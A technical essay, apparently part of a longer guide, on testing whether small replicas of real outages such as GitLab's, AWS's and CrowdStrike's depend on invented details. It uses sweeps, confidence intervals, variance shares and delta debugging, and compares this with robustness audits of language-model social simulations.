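Reproducing a large outage doesn't usually require a large replica. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, including Cassandra, Redis and the Hadoop file system. Most had occurred on large clusters, but 84% could occur on two machines or fewer and 98% on three or fewer. The figures were almost the same for the 48 failures that affected all or most users. None depended on what the users' data contained.

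Only one failure needed more than 1,024 machines. The number of simultaneous connections to Redis exceeded an operating-system limit, and the software didn't handle the resulting error. The failure closely resembles the Kinesis outage, and lowering the limit would probably reproduce it on a few machines.

These percentages may be too optimistic for outage replicas. Yuan and colleagues took their cases from the bug trackers of open-source projects and left out problems raised only in discussion forums, where misconfigurations are more common. They also reproduced only 73 of the failures and judged the others from the reports, logs and source code. Public postmortems come disproportionately from companies with very large systems. Still, the MongoDB experiment needed only three database servers, and Alvaro and colleagues report that models with three or fewer servers reproduce many of the metastable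 failures they see in industry.

When an outage depends on size, the builder can sometimes directly trigger what size would have caused. HBase, one of the databases that Yuan and colleagues studied, splits a table when it grows past a threshold, but a tester can also force a small table to split. This is useful if the fault lies in the splitting, but the builder then can't use the replica to tell whether the original table was large enough to split.

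*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that uses a similar shortcut to search for failures that keep themselves going. One example is the AWS outage of 30 July 2024, in which a management program moved too many pieces of data, called shards, onto a few servers. Those servers' status reports grew so large that they arrived late, so the program treated the servers as unhealthy and moved their shards to others, which then failed in the same way. To imitate large workloads in small tests, the tool adds delays of between 100 milliseconds and 8 seconds to loops in the software. The researchers also shorten the timeouts to between 10 and 20 seconds, after confirming that the software's normal tests still pass. The tool found 15 new faults in five open-source systems, including one in HBase that resembles the AWS outage.

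The builder should copy the check on the shortened timeouts by rerunning the do-nothing control and the safe action after lowering any limit. Added delays need more caution, because the builder is assuming that a large workload would be that slow. If the ledger lists the number of shards as an invented detail, a fixed delay would make every number of shards look harmless. The builder can instead time the status report with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 real shards and see how the delay grows.

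### Finding the threshold

The builder should begin by writing the suspected threshold as an inequality. In a GitLab replica, if db2 needs all the log written during the copy from db1, the safe action works only if

time to copy × log written per second ≤ log that db1 keeps

If db1 keeps 1,024 MB of log and the copy runs at 100 MB a second, copying GitLab's 300 GB would take 3,000 seconds, and the safe action would fail if db1 wrote more than about 0.34 MB of log a second. At the same copy speed, a rebuild with 3 GB of data would finish copying in 30 seconds and tolerate 34 MB of log a second. Shrinking the database would therefore make the safe action look a hundred times more robust than it was. The builder can't correct this by dividing the retained log by 100, because that would leave about 10 MB and PostgreSQL keeps log in files of 16 MB. However, the builder can limit pg_basebackup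 to 1 MB a second, so that the small copy also takes 3,000 seconds.

The next step is a sweep, a series of runs that covers the whole plausible range in equal ratios. For the log traffic, the tester might try 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 MB a second. These six runs cover a 300-fold range, which would take 300 runs in steps of 0.01 MB a second.

Suppose the safe action works up to 0.3 and fails at 1. The tester then bisects the gap on a logarithmic scale, starting with 0.55, the square root of 0.3 × 1. If that fails, the next values are 0.41 and then 0.35. If they fail too, the threshold lies between 0.30 and 0.35, which agrees with the predicted 0.34. A result far from the prediction would mean that the inequality omitted something, such as extra log kept on db1. The nine runs take about eight hours.

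Bisecting before sweeping is risky when the failure occurs only within a window of values, and even a sweep can miss a narrow window. In Alvaro and colleagues' example, a tester who doubled the arrival rate from 4 to 8 to 16 requests a second would see a recovery at 8 and a failure at 16, and might conclude that there was a single threshold. A control run without the trigger would also fail at 16, which shows that the server is too small for that load. The tester should then search in small steps near the server's capacity, for example at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and bisect each edge of the window separately.

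The tester should repeat the runs on either side of the threshold. If the repeats disagree, the tester should report a band, from the last value at which every repeat works to the first at which every repeat fails. The threshold can also move when another quantity changes, as it did with memory in the garbage-collection experiment, so the sweep is worth repeating at a second value of whichever quantity seems most likely to move it. A value from each side of the threshold can then go into the covering array with the other details.

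The tester should report the threshold, the ratio between it and the baseline, and the evidence for where the real system lay. If the GitLab baseline writes 0.1 MB of log a second, the threshold is 3 to 3.5 times higher. A baseline close to its threshold may be realistic. The Kinesis replica uses all 24 of its permitted threads before the addition, but AWS's fleet was also close enough to its limit for a small addition to exceed it.

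A postmortem may show which side of the threshold the real system was on without giving a figure, as AWS's does. In other cases the tester has to estimate. GitLab's db2 couldn't fall behind faster than db1 wrote, so if its 4 GB lag built up over one to three hours, db1 must have been writing at least 0.4 to 1.1 MB of log a second, which is above the threshold. With the invented values for copying speed and retained log, the safe action would therefore work in the quiet baseline but probably fail under GitLab's load that evening.

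## How much variation is too much

After the runs, the tester has a list of variants that reproduced the outage and a list of variants that didn't. If neither list is empty, the tester has to decide whether the replica depends too much on the details its builder invented.

### The reproduction rate and its margin of error

Suppose 24 of 30 random variants reproduce. The reproduction rate is 80%, but another 30 variants from the same ledger would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the observed one. If p is the observed rate and n the number of variants, the usual textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 66% to 94% here. The Wilson interval suits small samples better:

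(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It runs from about 63% to 90%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared interval formulas on tens of thousands of simulated test results for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It fails worst when every result is a success, because it shrinks to a single point at 100% regardless of sample size. The Wilson interval spans 89% to 100% for 30 successes out of 30, and 44% to 100% for three out of three. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

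Only the random variants belong in this calculation, and each counts once, however often the tester repeated it. Five repeats of 30 variants make 150 runs. Treating them as 150 independent results would narrow the interval to between 73% and 86%, even though the tester had tried no new combinations.

Even when every variant tested reproduces the outage, other combinations of details might still fail to reproduce it. If 5% of all combinations failed, the chance that n random variants would miss all of them is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A tester with 59 random variants and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of combinations fail. The number is 29 for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Allowing for one failure at the 5% limit takes 93 variants, and the tester should settle on that number before starting. Nuclear engineers call this calculation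 Wilks' formula. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced it to their field in the early 1990s.

A sample can contain no failures even when failures are possible. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with an imaginary device that has 2,500 possible states, a few of which break a safety limit. Of 100 random samples of 90 states each, 45 contained no violation.

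### Why there is no pass mark

The reproduction rate and its interval describe only the combinations the ledger allows, in the proportions it assigns. Suppose again that Datadog had named only Ubuntu, and that the ledger lists versions 20.04 and 22.04 as equally likely. About half of the random variants will run 20.04 and keep working after the security update, so the rate can't be much above 50%. Datadog actually ran 20.04 on less than a tenth of its machines. With those proportions, the same replica's rate could be above 90%.

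Leaving a detail out of the ledger fixes it at its baseline value, which usually raises the rate, as does narrowing its range. If everyone had to reach, say, 90%, builders would have a reason to keep their ledgers short and their ranges narrow, and the most careful tester might get the lowest rate.

Which variants fail also matters. GitLab's log traffic that evening was probably above the threshold at which the replica's safe action stops working. If most of the ledger's range lies below that threshold, the replica might reproduce in 90% of variants and fail in the ones that most resemble GitLab. But a 40% reproduction rate may be acceptable if every failure involves a software version that a second source later rules out.

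For these reasons, a reader can learn very little from a rate alone. The tester should publish it with the ledger, the number of variants and the interval.

### Dividing the variation among the details

Variance shares, or Sobol indices, show how much each detail contributes to the differences between variants. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) points out that most methods of this kind assume a continuous outcome. But engineers also apply variance shares to structures that either fail or hold, as in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024), and the same approach works for a replica.

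The tester scores each variant 1 if it reproduces the outage and 0 if it doesn't. If a proportion p of the variants reproduce it, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). This is zero when all variants give the same result and highest, at 0.25, when half reproduce the outage. To find how much of the variance a detail accounts for, the tester averages the scores for each of the detail's values, then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance.

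In the earlier example with a spare disk, a database and a hostname style, six of the eight combinations reproduce the outage, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

| Source of variation | Average scores | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disk size | 1 if ample, 0.5 if small | 0.0625 | 1/3 |
| Database size | 1 if small, 0.5 if large | 0.0625 | 1/3 |
| Hostname style | 0.75 for both | 0 | 0 |
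| Interaction of disk and database | 1 for three of the four pairs, 0 for the fourth | 0.1875 − 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 0.0625 | 1/3 |

A detail's total effect is its own share plus the shares of all the interactions it takes part in, so the disk and the database each have a total effect of 2/3. A detail whose total effect is zero is harmless across its whole range in the ledger. Having a zero share of its own doesn't prove a detail is harmless, because it could still matter in combination with others.

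The tester can also calculate a detail's own share from the failures. Small disks make up half of the ledger but all of the failures, so the ratio of their share of the failures to their share of the ledger is 2. For ample disks the ratio is 0. The variance of these two ratios is 1, and multiplying it by the odds of failure (1/4 divided by 3/4) again gives 1/3. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) describes this shortcut and warns that calculating total effects this way is practical only with few inputs. With five or six failures, any of these shares is a rough estimate.

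### Comparing the invented details with the documented cause

The tester can also use variance shares to compare the invented details with the documented cause. In GitLab's failed recovery, the cause is the broken backup, which the tester can treat as one more detail with two values, on with pg_dump 9.2 and off with pg_dump 9.6. This doubles the eight combinations to 16. Six of the eight combinations with the cause on reproduce the failure, as before, and none of the eight with it off do, because the standard restore works.

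- The overall rate is 6/16 = 0.375, so the total variance is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.2344.
- The average score is 0.75 with the cause on and 0 with it off. Both are 0.375 away from the overall average, so the variance due to the cause alone is 0.375² = 0.1406.
- The cause alone therefore explains 0.1406 / 0.2344 = 60% of the variance.
- The other 40% involves invented details. Half of it comes from the disk, the database and their interaction, and half from interactions between these and the cause.

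A tester who has run the cause-removed control in every variant already has the data for this. The outcome to score is whether the restore fails, not whether the full mechanism check passes, because that check requires a version error from pg_dump and so can never pass with the cause removed. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to simulated societies. A pattern's appearance doesn't show which rule produced it, so the study measures the effect of an intervention and tests whether it holds across different models and wordings.

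One could call a replica sound if the documented cause explains more of the variance in outcomes than the invented details do. This criterion can reveal a fault that the reproduction rate doesn't. Suppose every variant reproduces the outage, but in half of them the restore also fails with a working backup tool, because the deletion comes before the first nightly backup. The reproduction rate is 100%, but the documented cause explains only a third of the variance.

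If the restore always works with the cause off, though, the criterion adds nothing. With the cause on in half of the runs, its share is then r / (2 − r), where r is the reproduction rate, and this exceeds one half whenever r is above two thirds. The criterion amounts to a pass mark of 67%, and it depends on the ledger's proportions just as any other pass mark does. In the disk example, the result changes with how common small disks are:

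| Variants with a small disk | Reproduction rate | Variance explained by the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 55% | 38% |

The cause's share also depends on the proportion of runs in which the cause is on. Raising that proportion from 50% to 90% cuts the share from 60% to 23%, although every variant behaves as before. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) presents one method for measuring this dependence. A simpler option is to recalculate the shares from the existing results with different weights. If a reasonable change of weights reverses the comparison, the report should give both versions.

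*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for language models that stand in for participants in behavioural studies. Scores varied by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points across three wordings of the same instructions, depending on the model and the study, and by 3.2 to 24.4 points across four designs of the simulated participant. The design mattered more in all four tests, though four designs give scores more chance to vary than three wordings do. In the two tests on the larger study, changing the wording still moved the score about half as far as changing the design.

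### Three verdicts, fixed before the runs

Instead of a pass mark, a tester could choose among three verdicts. They are a proposal, not an established standard.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces throughout | Every valid variant reproduces, and there are enough of them for the confidence the tester wants | 59 random variants and no failures |
| Reproduces under a condition the sources support | Every variant that meets the condition reproduces, and the sources indicate that the real system met it | A Datadog replica that reproduces only on Ubuntu 22.04 |
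| Rests on invented details | Some variants fail, and no condition supported by the sources separates them from the rest | A GitLab replica whose safe action needs a spare disk big enough for the whole database |

The closest precedent is the "audit card" that *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes for claims based on simulated societies. The card classifies a claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive because the audit covered too little or was too imprecise. The same caution applies to replicas, and a tester with only ten variants should withhold a verdict.

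The second verdict requires evidence from outside the replica. Bernaille's account of the Datadog outage names Ubuntu 22.04, so needing that version doesn't count against a replica. The spare disk leads to the third verdict, because the builder added that step to the safe action and GitLab mentioned no such disk. The GitLab replica that works only when the database writes little log also gets the third verdict, since the evidence points to heavier traffic. A replica that gets the third verdict could still be right, because the real system may have had exactly the values the builder invented, but nobody can tell from the sources.

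Testers should fix the rules in advance because results like these leave a lot of room for choice. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) gives an example from a neighbouring field, where some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Cummins repeated one such published study with 66 other defensible set-ups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher free to choose the set-up afterwards could have reported either a poor match or a good one.

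The ledger already fixes the ranges before the first run. The tester should also write down their weights, the number of variants, what counts as the outage and what evidence would support a condition. If the tester finds a condition only by looking at the failures, new variants are needed to confirm it. With eight details and three values each, two random variants typically match on two or three details by chance, so two unrelated failures will nearly always seem to have something in common.

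### Why variants do worse than the baseline

The builder adjusted the baseline until it reproduced the outage, so variants of the baseline will tend to reproduce it less well, even if the builder made no mistakes.

Suppose a ledger lists eight invented details with three possible values each, and the outage occurs only when three of those details take particular values. Just 1 combination in 27 reproduces the outage, but a builder who keeps trying will eventually find one, which becomes the baseline. Ten of the 16 variants that differ from this baseline in a single detail still reproduce the outage, compared with fewer than 4% of a large random sample of combinations. The baseline's success is almost no evidence about the other combinations, so it should not count towards the reproduction rate.

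The same bias affects the comparison with the documented cause. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Propensity Inference*, a study of unsanctioned behaviour by language models, that it is circular to tune a set-up until an effect appears, remove one feature, and credit that feature when the effect weakens. A replica tuned this way might stop failing after almost any change. If a tester replaces pg_dump 9.2 with 9.6 only in the baseline and the restore works, the documented cause may be responsible, or the new package may have disturbed something else. To help separate the two explanations, the tester can run the control in many variants and check that harmless changes of a similar size leave the outage in place.

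The builder can also reduce the bias at the start by adjusting several randomly chosen versions of the replica together and keeping only the changes that help most of them. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with their own test environments.

Fixing a typing error in a script or correcting a documented version number doesn't cause this problem, because it brings the replica closer to the real system. The problem comes from adjustments like adding memory or shrinking a database until the outage appears, and the builder should keep a log of every such attempt. The ledger should give a wide range to the last invented value the builder changed before the replica first reproduced the outage. If the builder needed 30 attempts and changed only invented values, most combinations of those values probably don't reproduce it.

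### Audits of simulated societies

Several research groups have recently tested how much a simulation's conclusions depend on arbitrary choices. In their simulations, language models play people who bargain, argue or spread rumours. The researcher has to choose the wording and layout of each simulated person's written description, how to present past events, and much else that no theory determines. These choices resemble the invented details of a replica.

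In the main experiment by Ye and colleagues, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers told the players to maximise their long-term payoff and look for weaknesses in the opponent. They wrote these instructions as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran 30 games per version with each of four models.

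| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph and 23% with the list, so Ye and colleagues rated the claim that the agents cooperate stably as sensitive to implementation. The paragraph, list and table versions also differ by a few words, so the layout may not explain the whole effect, but few researchers would have expected the layout or the wording differences to matter. A tester who had tried only the table as an alternative would have found GPT-5.2 almost perfectly stable.

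Other changes had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing the same game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by up to 19 points, and presenting the history of earlier rounds differently changed it by up to 6.

The effects also depended on the opponent. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points between two copies of the model. Switching to the table changed it by 59 points against the fixed strategies and 1 point between copies. Testing one part in isolation can therefore understate or exaggerate its effect on the whole. For the same reason, finding out whether the filesystem changes the outcome requires runs of the complete replica, not just timing a deletion on two filesystems.

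The second experiment simulated a social network of 100 users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When the researchers rewrote the users' profiles from lists to prose, GPT-5.2 made the same type of move, such as a reply or a repost, in 99.7% of matched decisions, but directed it at the same person in only 55%. The researchers also measured how strongly users favoured people who shared their opinion, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (responding to nobody else). This score fell by 0.19 for GPT-5.2 and by less than 0.04 for the other three models. Ye and colleagues rated the claim that an echo chamber forms as inconclusive, because nobody had defined how strong the preference must be to count as an echo chamber. A tester who hasn't defined what counts as the outage before the runs will have the same difficulty.

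The same group's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports a conclusion that did change. With few initial links between like-minded users, 46% of interactions were between people of the same opinion. Slightly more such links raised the share to 54%, turning a mostly mixed network into a mostly divided one. The researchers treat this as a real social condition that limits the claim, much like a condition in a replica that the sources support. Giving the best-connected positions to users of different opinions changed only the strength of the division, with the share of same-opinion interactions staying between 69% and 76%.

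The two papers disagree on some smaller effects. In the earlier one, showing GPT-5.2's users ten posts instead of five raised the measure of preference by 0.030, a significant difference, while making users active more often had no significant effect. In the later one, the number of posts made almost no difference (0.001), but activity had a significant effect. The papers' different significance tests can't explain why the estimate shrank from 0.030 to 0.001, so an audit needs repeating too.

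Other audits also find that only some choices matter. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that whether a simulation reproduces known human effects depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the number of simulated people or the amount of background information. Williams and Hosseinichimeh's *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) reports that in a simulated epidemic, renaming the agents or changing "knows about" a virus to "is aware of" it had no significant effect. Changing "knows" to "learns" made the agents more cautious, as the researchers had predicted. They ran each version only five times, so the other changes may still have a small effect.

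Ye and colleagues answer the objection that such audits are too burdensome by matching the audit to the claim. A simulation that only suggests an idea needs a light check, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. The same rule can apply to replicas. The third verdict is acceptable for an engineer who uses a replica to practise typing recovery commands, but not for a researcher who publishes a claim about why the original system failed.

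### What agreement between variants proves

Suppose 59 variants of a replica all reproduce the outage. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much this kind of agreement proves. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins pointed out that every model of a natural population contains false simplifications. He proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results on which they agree. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later developed this argument, reasoning that if models that differ in many ways give the same result, the result probably comes from the structure they share. By the same reasoning, the outage probably comes from the documented details, because the variants share those and differ in the invented ones.

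Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models may also share a false assumption. The models' agreement might then come from that assumption, and building more models of the same kind would not reveal it.

The objection is strongest for a replica's structural inventions, because variants usually inherit their parts, layout and order of events from the baseline. If the script always deletes GitLab's data before the first nightly backup, all 59 variants will agree because of a mistake in the schedule. The cause-removed control would expose that mistake, but it can't expose every shared invention. For example, GitLab didn't explain what had used up db1's replication connections. If every variant starts the safe action with those connections free, pg_basebackup will always connect, although it might not have on the real server.

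*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes a similar weakness in simulated societies. Many consist only of agents that exchange messages, without the ranking systems and rules that shape behaviour on a real platform. A researcher could try hundreds of wordings in such a simulation and never learn what difference the missing parts make.

A replica is easier to defend than a biological model, because the sources confirm some of what its variants share. For example, all the GitLab variants use PostgreSQL 9.6, as GitLab did. Orzack and Sober's objection applies only to the invented details that all the variants share, and the tester can find these by checking the ledger for inventions with no alternative tried. The objection also weakens only the evidence from variants that agree. If one variant fails to reproduce the outage, the outcome depends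 on something the builder invented, whatever else the variants have in common.

The tester can then vary the shared invented details directly, by moving a job to another machine, replacing containers with virtual machines or changing the order of events. An independent rebuild from the same sources varies many of these details at once. Wang and colleagues had a second model make 11 such rebuilds.

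Structural variants take more work than changes to a settings file, so there will usually be only a few, and the tester should report them separately. If all 59 sets of values tried on one structure reproduce the outage, they support the claim that fewer than 5% of combinations fail on that structure. If the tester also builds four different structures and all of them reproduce the outage, the Wilson interval for the share of structures that reproduce it still runs from 51% to 100%, and that assumes the builder drew the four at random.

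## Finding the responsible detail and repairing the replica

When some variants reproduce the outage and others don't, the tester has to find out which invented details are responsible. The tester can start by comparing one variant of each kind, but two random variants of an eight-detail ledger usually differ in five or six details, and sometimes in all eight. Delta debugging narrows those differences down to the few that change the outcome.

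### How delta debugging works

Zeller, in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, describes an update that changed 178,000 lines of the debugger GDB and stopped it from working with his own software. His tool applied and tested different selections of the changes, and found the one responsible within a few hours. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, applied the idea to a program's input. The Mozilla browser had crashed after 95 user actions on a web page of 896 lines, and 139 automatic runs cut this to three actions and one line.

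The tester starts with one variant of the replica that reproduces the outage (A) and one that doesn't (B), ideally the pair that differs in the fewest details. Each test is a new variant that takes some of the differing values from B and the rest from A. If it fails to reproduce the outage in the same way that B fails, the values from B are enough to cause that failure, and the tester can set the other differences aside.

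Take the GitLab replica whose safe action copies db2's old data to a spare disk before clearing the directory, and suppose that A and B differ in eight details:

| No. | Detail | Variant A | Variant B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Minor release of PostgreSQL | 9.6.1 | 9.6.0 |
| 2 | Filesystem on db1 | ext4 | XFS |
| 3 | Spare disk | 50 GB | 20 GB |
| 4 | Name of the backup server | app-01 | worker01 |
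| 5 | Age at which old backups disappear | 7 days | 1 day |
| 6 | Database | 3 GB | 30 GB |
| 7 | Application servers | 2 | 20 |
| 8 | Limit on semaphore sets | 128 | 500 |

The safe action fails in B because 30 GB doesn't fit on a 20 GB disk. A log message might show this immediately, but the search also works without such a message. The tests below follow an example from Zeller in which changes 3 and 6 cause a failure only when combined.

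| Test | Values taken from B | Result | What the tester learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reproduces | These four are not enough |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Reproduces | The problem needs a value from each half |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Reproduces | 1 and 2 are not the missing partner |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Does not | The partner is 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Does not | It is 3, the spare disk |
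| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Does not | The other value is 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Reproduces | It is 6, the database |

Neither half causes the problem alone, so after test 2 the tester searches each half while keeping all of B's values in the other.

### Where plain bisection misleads

A tester who bisects by adding B's values to variant A in order would blame the wrong detail. The outage reproduces with values 1 to 4, doesn't with 1 to 6, and does with 1 to 5, so after three tests the tester would blame value 6, the size of the database. But A with only the larger database still reproduces the outage, because A's spare disk is big enough. The tester would look for evidence about the database when the doubtful invention is the disk.

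Going back to A's values after every success is worse. The outage reproduces with values 1 to 4, so the tester assumes that the responsible value is among 5 to 8. It also reproduces with values 5 and 6, and then with 7 alone, which leaves value 8, the limit on semaphore sets. That limit has nothing to do with the outage, and no test during the search failed to reproduce it.

Zeller and Hildebrandt's paper includes a fast version of delta debugging that looks for one difference instead of a complete set. When every test gives a clear result, it amounts to a binary search and always returns exactly one difference. Here it would return the disk or the database but not both.

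Testing two more variants catches these mistakes. Variant A with only the suspected values from B should go wrong, and variant B with A's values for those details should reproduce the outage. If B still goes wrong, it has another problem and the search has to start again. Zeller describes such a case in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. A C compiler crashed on one program, but applying 31 optimisation options together stopped the crash. His search found one option responsible. When he removed it from the list and searched again, he found a second option that stopped the crash by itself.

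The seven-test search is certain to find a minimal set only if adding more of B's values never brings the outage back. Replicas can break this rule. For example, heavy traffic from B might make db2 fall behind unless the variant also takes B's larger amount of retained log. Zeller and Hildebrandt's main algorithm, ddmin, works without the rule. It divides the differences into groups, tests each group alone and then everything except that group, and keeps any smaller set that still goes wrong. If no set does, it makes the groups smaller. In the GitLab example, it needs 16 different variants to reach the same pair.

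The result is 1-minimal, meaning that changing any one of the remaining values back makes the problem disappear, though changing two back together might not. For n differences, ddmin takes at most n² + 3n tests, or 88 for eight. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) compares ddmin with newer versions on 76 benchmarks and still calls it the cornerstone of this kind of search. With only eight differences, there is little reason to use anything more elaborate.

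### Keeping the search on the same problem

A search like this can end on a different failure from the one it started with. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to nroff, a program that formats documents, and reduced a 1,000-character input to two characters that still crashed it, but the crash was a different one. When they counted only crashes at the same point in the program as the original, 60 characters remained.

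Before starting, the tester should therefore write down how B fails, in this case that the copy to the spare disk stops. If a mixed variant doesn't build, or fails because pg_basebackup can't connect, the result is unresolved and isn't evidence about the disk. The description shouldn't be too exact, though, because if the tester compares complete log files, even the name of the backup server will seem to matter.

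The rules in the ledger can reduce the number of unresolved tests. The tester should change interdependent values as a group and can skip combinations known to be impossible. In one of Zeller's examples, three of eight changes worked only as a group, and knowing this in advance would have reduced the number of tests from 16 to five.

Unstable variants also mislead the search. Suppose B's values make the safe action fail in 80% of runs. Tests 4, 5 and 6 should all show the problem, but with one run each, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51%. If each test is run three times and any failure counts as showing the problem, the chance rises to (1 − 0.2³)³, or 98%. V8's *Flake bisect*, the guide to a tool for Google's JavaScript engine, describes a calibration step before the search and warns that it can't succeed with one-in-a-million failures. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* presents a method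 that treats each result as evidence rather than proof and starts from the changes most likely to be at fault. In a study of more than 13,000 test breakages at Google, the method located the faulty change more accurately than bisection.

### Three things a dependence can mean

The search ends with a statement such as "the safe action fails when the spare disk is small and the database is large", which doesn't explain why the replica behaves this way. There are three possible explanations.

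It may be a fault of the replica, as it is here, because the builder added the spare disk and GitLab never mentioned one.

The detail may also be a real precondition that the report left out. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its detection rules that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of rule had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. The mismatch got through testing and several live releases, partly because those rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the missing value made no difference. One of the rules released on 19 July had a non-wildcard criterion in that field.

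A builder who knew only that a new rule had crashed the software would have had to invent the content of that field. Testing variants would have shown that the software crashed when the field held a real criterion but not when it held a wildcard, which the first accounts of the outage didn't explain.

Another possibility is that the real outage needed an unlucky coincidence. On 19 October 2025, the main internet address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, stopped working in Northern Virginia. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes plans listing the servers the address should lead to. Three others, called DNS Enactors, apply the plans independently. Each checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

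AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that one Enactor was unusually slow that night. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted the old plan while it was in use, which left the address empty. AWS calls this an "unlikely interaction".

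AWS doesn't say how long the delay was, so a builder has to invent it. If the ledger allows a wide range of delays, few variants will reproduce the outage, and that low rate is faithful to what happened. But the rate depends on the range the builder chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often AWS should have expected the outage.

### Evidence that separates them

Coincidence is the most convenient explanation, because it lets the tester treat a poor result as realistic. The tester should accept it only if a source describes the events coming together, as AWS's summary does. The explanation is stronger if the system had already been through one of the conditions without failing. At GitLab, for example, spam had probably caused similar but milder trouble during the week before the outage, which suggests that spam alone wasn't enough to cause it.

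Repeated runs of the same variant also help distinguish a timing problem from a missing precondition. If the outage depends on timing, it will occur in some runs and not in others, while a missing precondition, such as the content of CrowdStrike's 21st field, gives the same result every time.

Archived configuration is the best evidence for a precondition, because it can show the value directly. GitLab's installation package is open source, so a builder can look up the settings it contained in January 2017. Those might explain, for instance, why GitLab gave 3 as the default number of replication connections.

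The next sources to check are issue trackers. GitLab's postmortem lists 13 numbered issues for follow-up work, including one to set max_connections to a sane value and one to improve the replication instructions. The replication issue is a good place to check whether engineers normally saved the old data before clearing db2. Reports of smaller incidents can also help. For example, in its issue about the November 2016 outage, GitLab recorded when engineers logged in to db1 and what they did there.

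Release notes can reveal a precondition that the organisation didn't know about. The replication bug mentioned in EDB's post may be one. A builder can test this by running a diagnostic variant on 9.6.2, the next release, as long as the result doesn't count towards the reproduction rate. If the safe action fails on 9.6.1 and works on 9.6.2, the bug becomes a serious candidate.

The builder should also check for later reports before concluding that a detail is undocumented. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) notes that the full root cause analysis expands on what the company had shared earlier.

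If the documents don't settle the question, the builder can ask the people who wrote them. A narrow question, such as "Did you copy db2's data anywhere before wiping it?", is easier to answer than a request for the whole configuration. Sometimes only those people know the answer. Andrew Helwer doubted that anyone outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the DynamoDB bug, in a message that Felipe (2025) quotes on a mailing list about TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can check them.

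A day after Helwer's message, Younas (2025) reproduced a simplified version of the race condition in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. He worked from AWS's summary and a few stated assumptions, such as two Enactors instead of three. He warned that his model would differ from the real system and asked readers for corrections. The model shows that the published sequence of events can happen, but only AWS can say whether its software worked that way in detail.

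### Choosing a repair

The best repair is to replace the invented detail with a value that a source documents or implies. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, for example, gives the number of fields, so nobody needs to invent it. This repair works whenever the evidence gives a value or a narrow range for the responsible detail.

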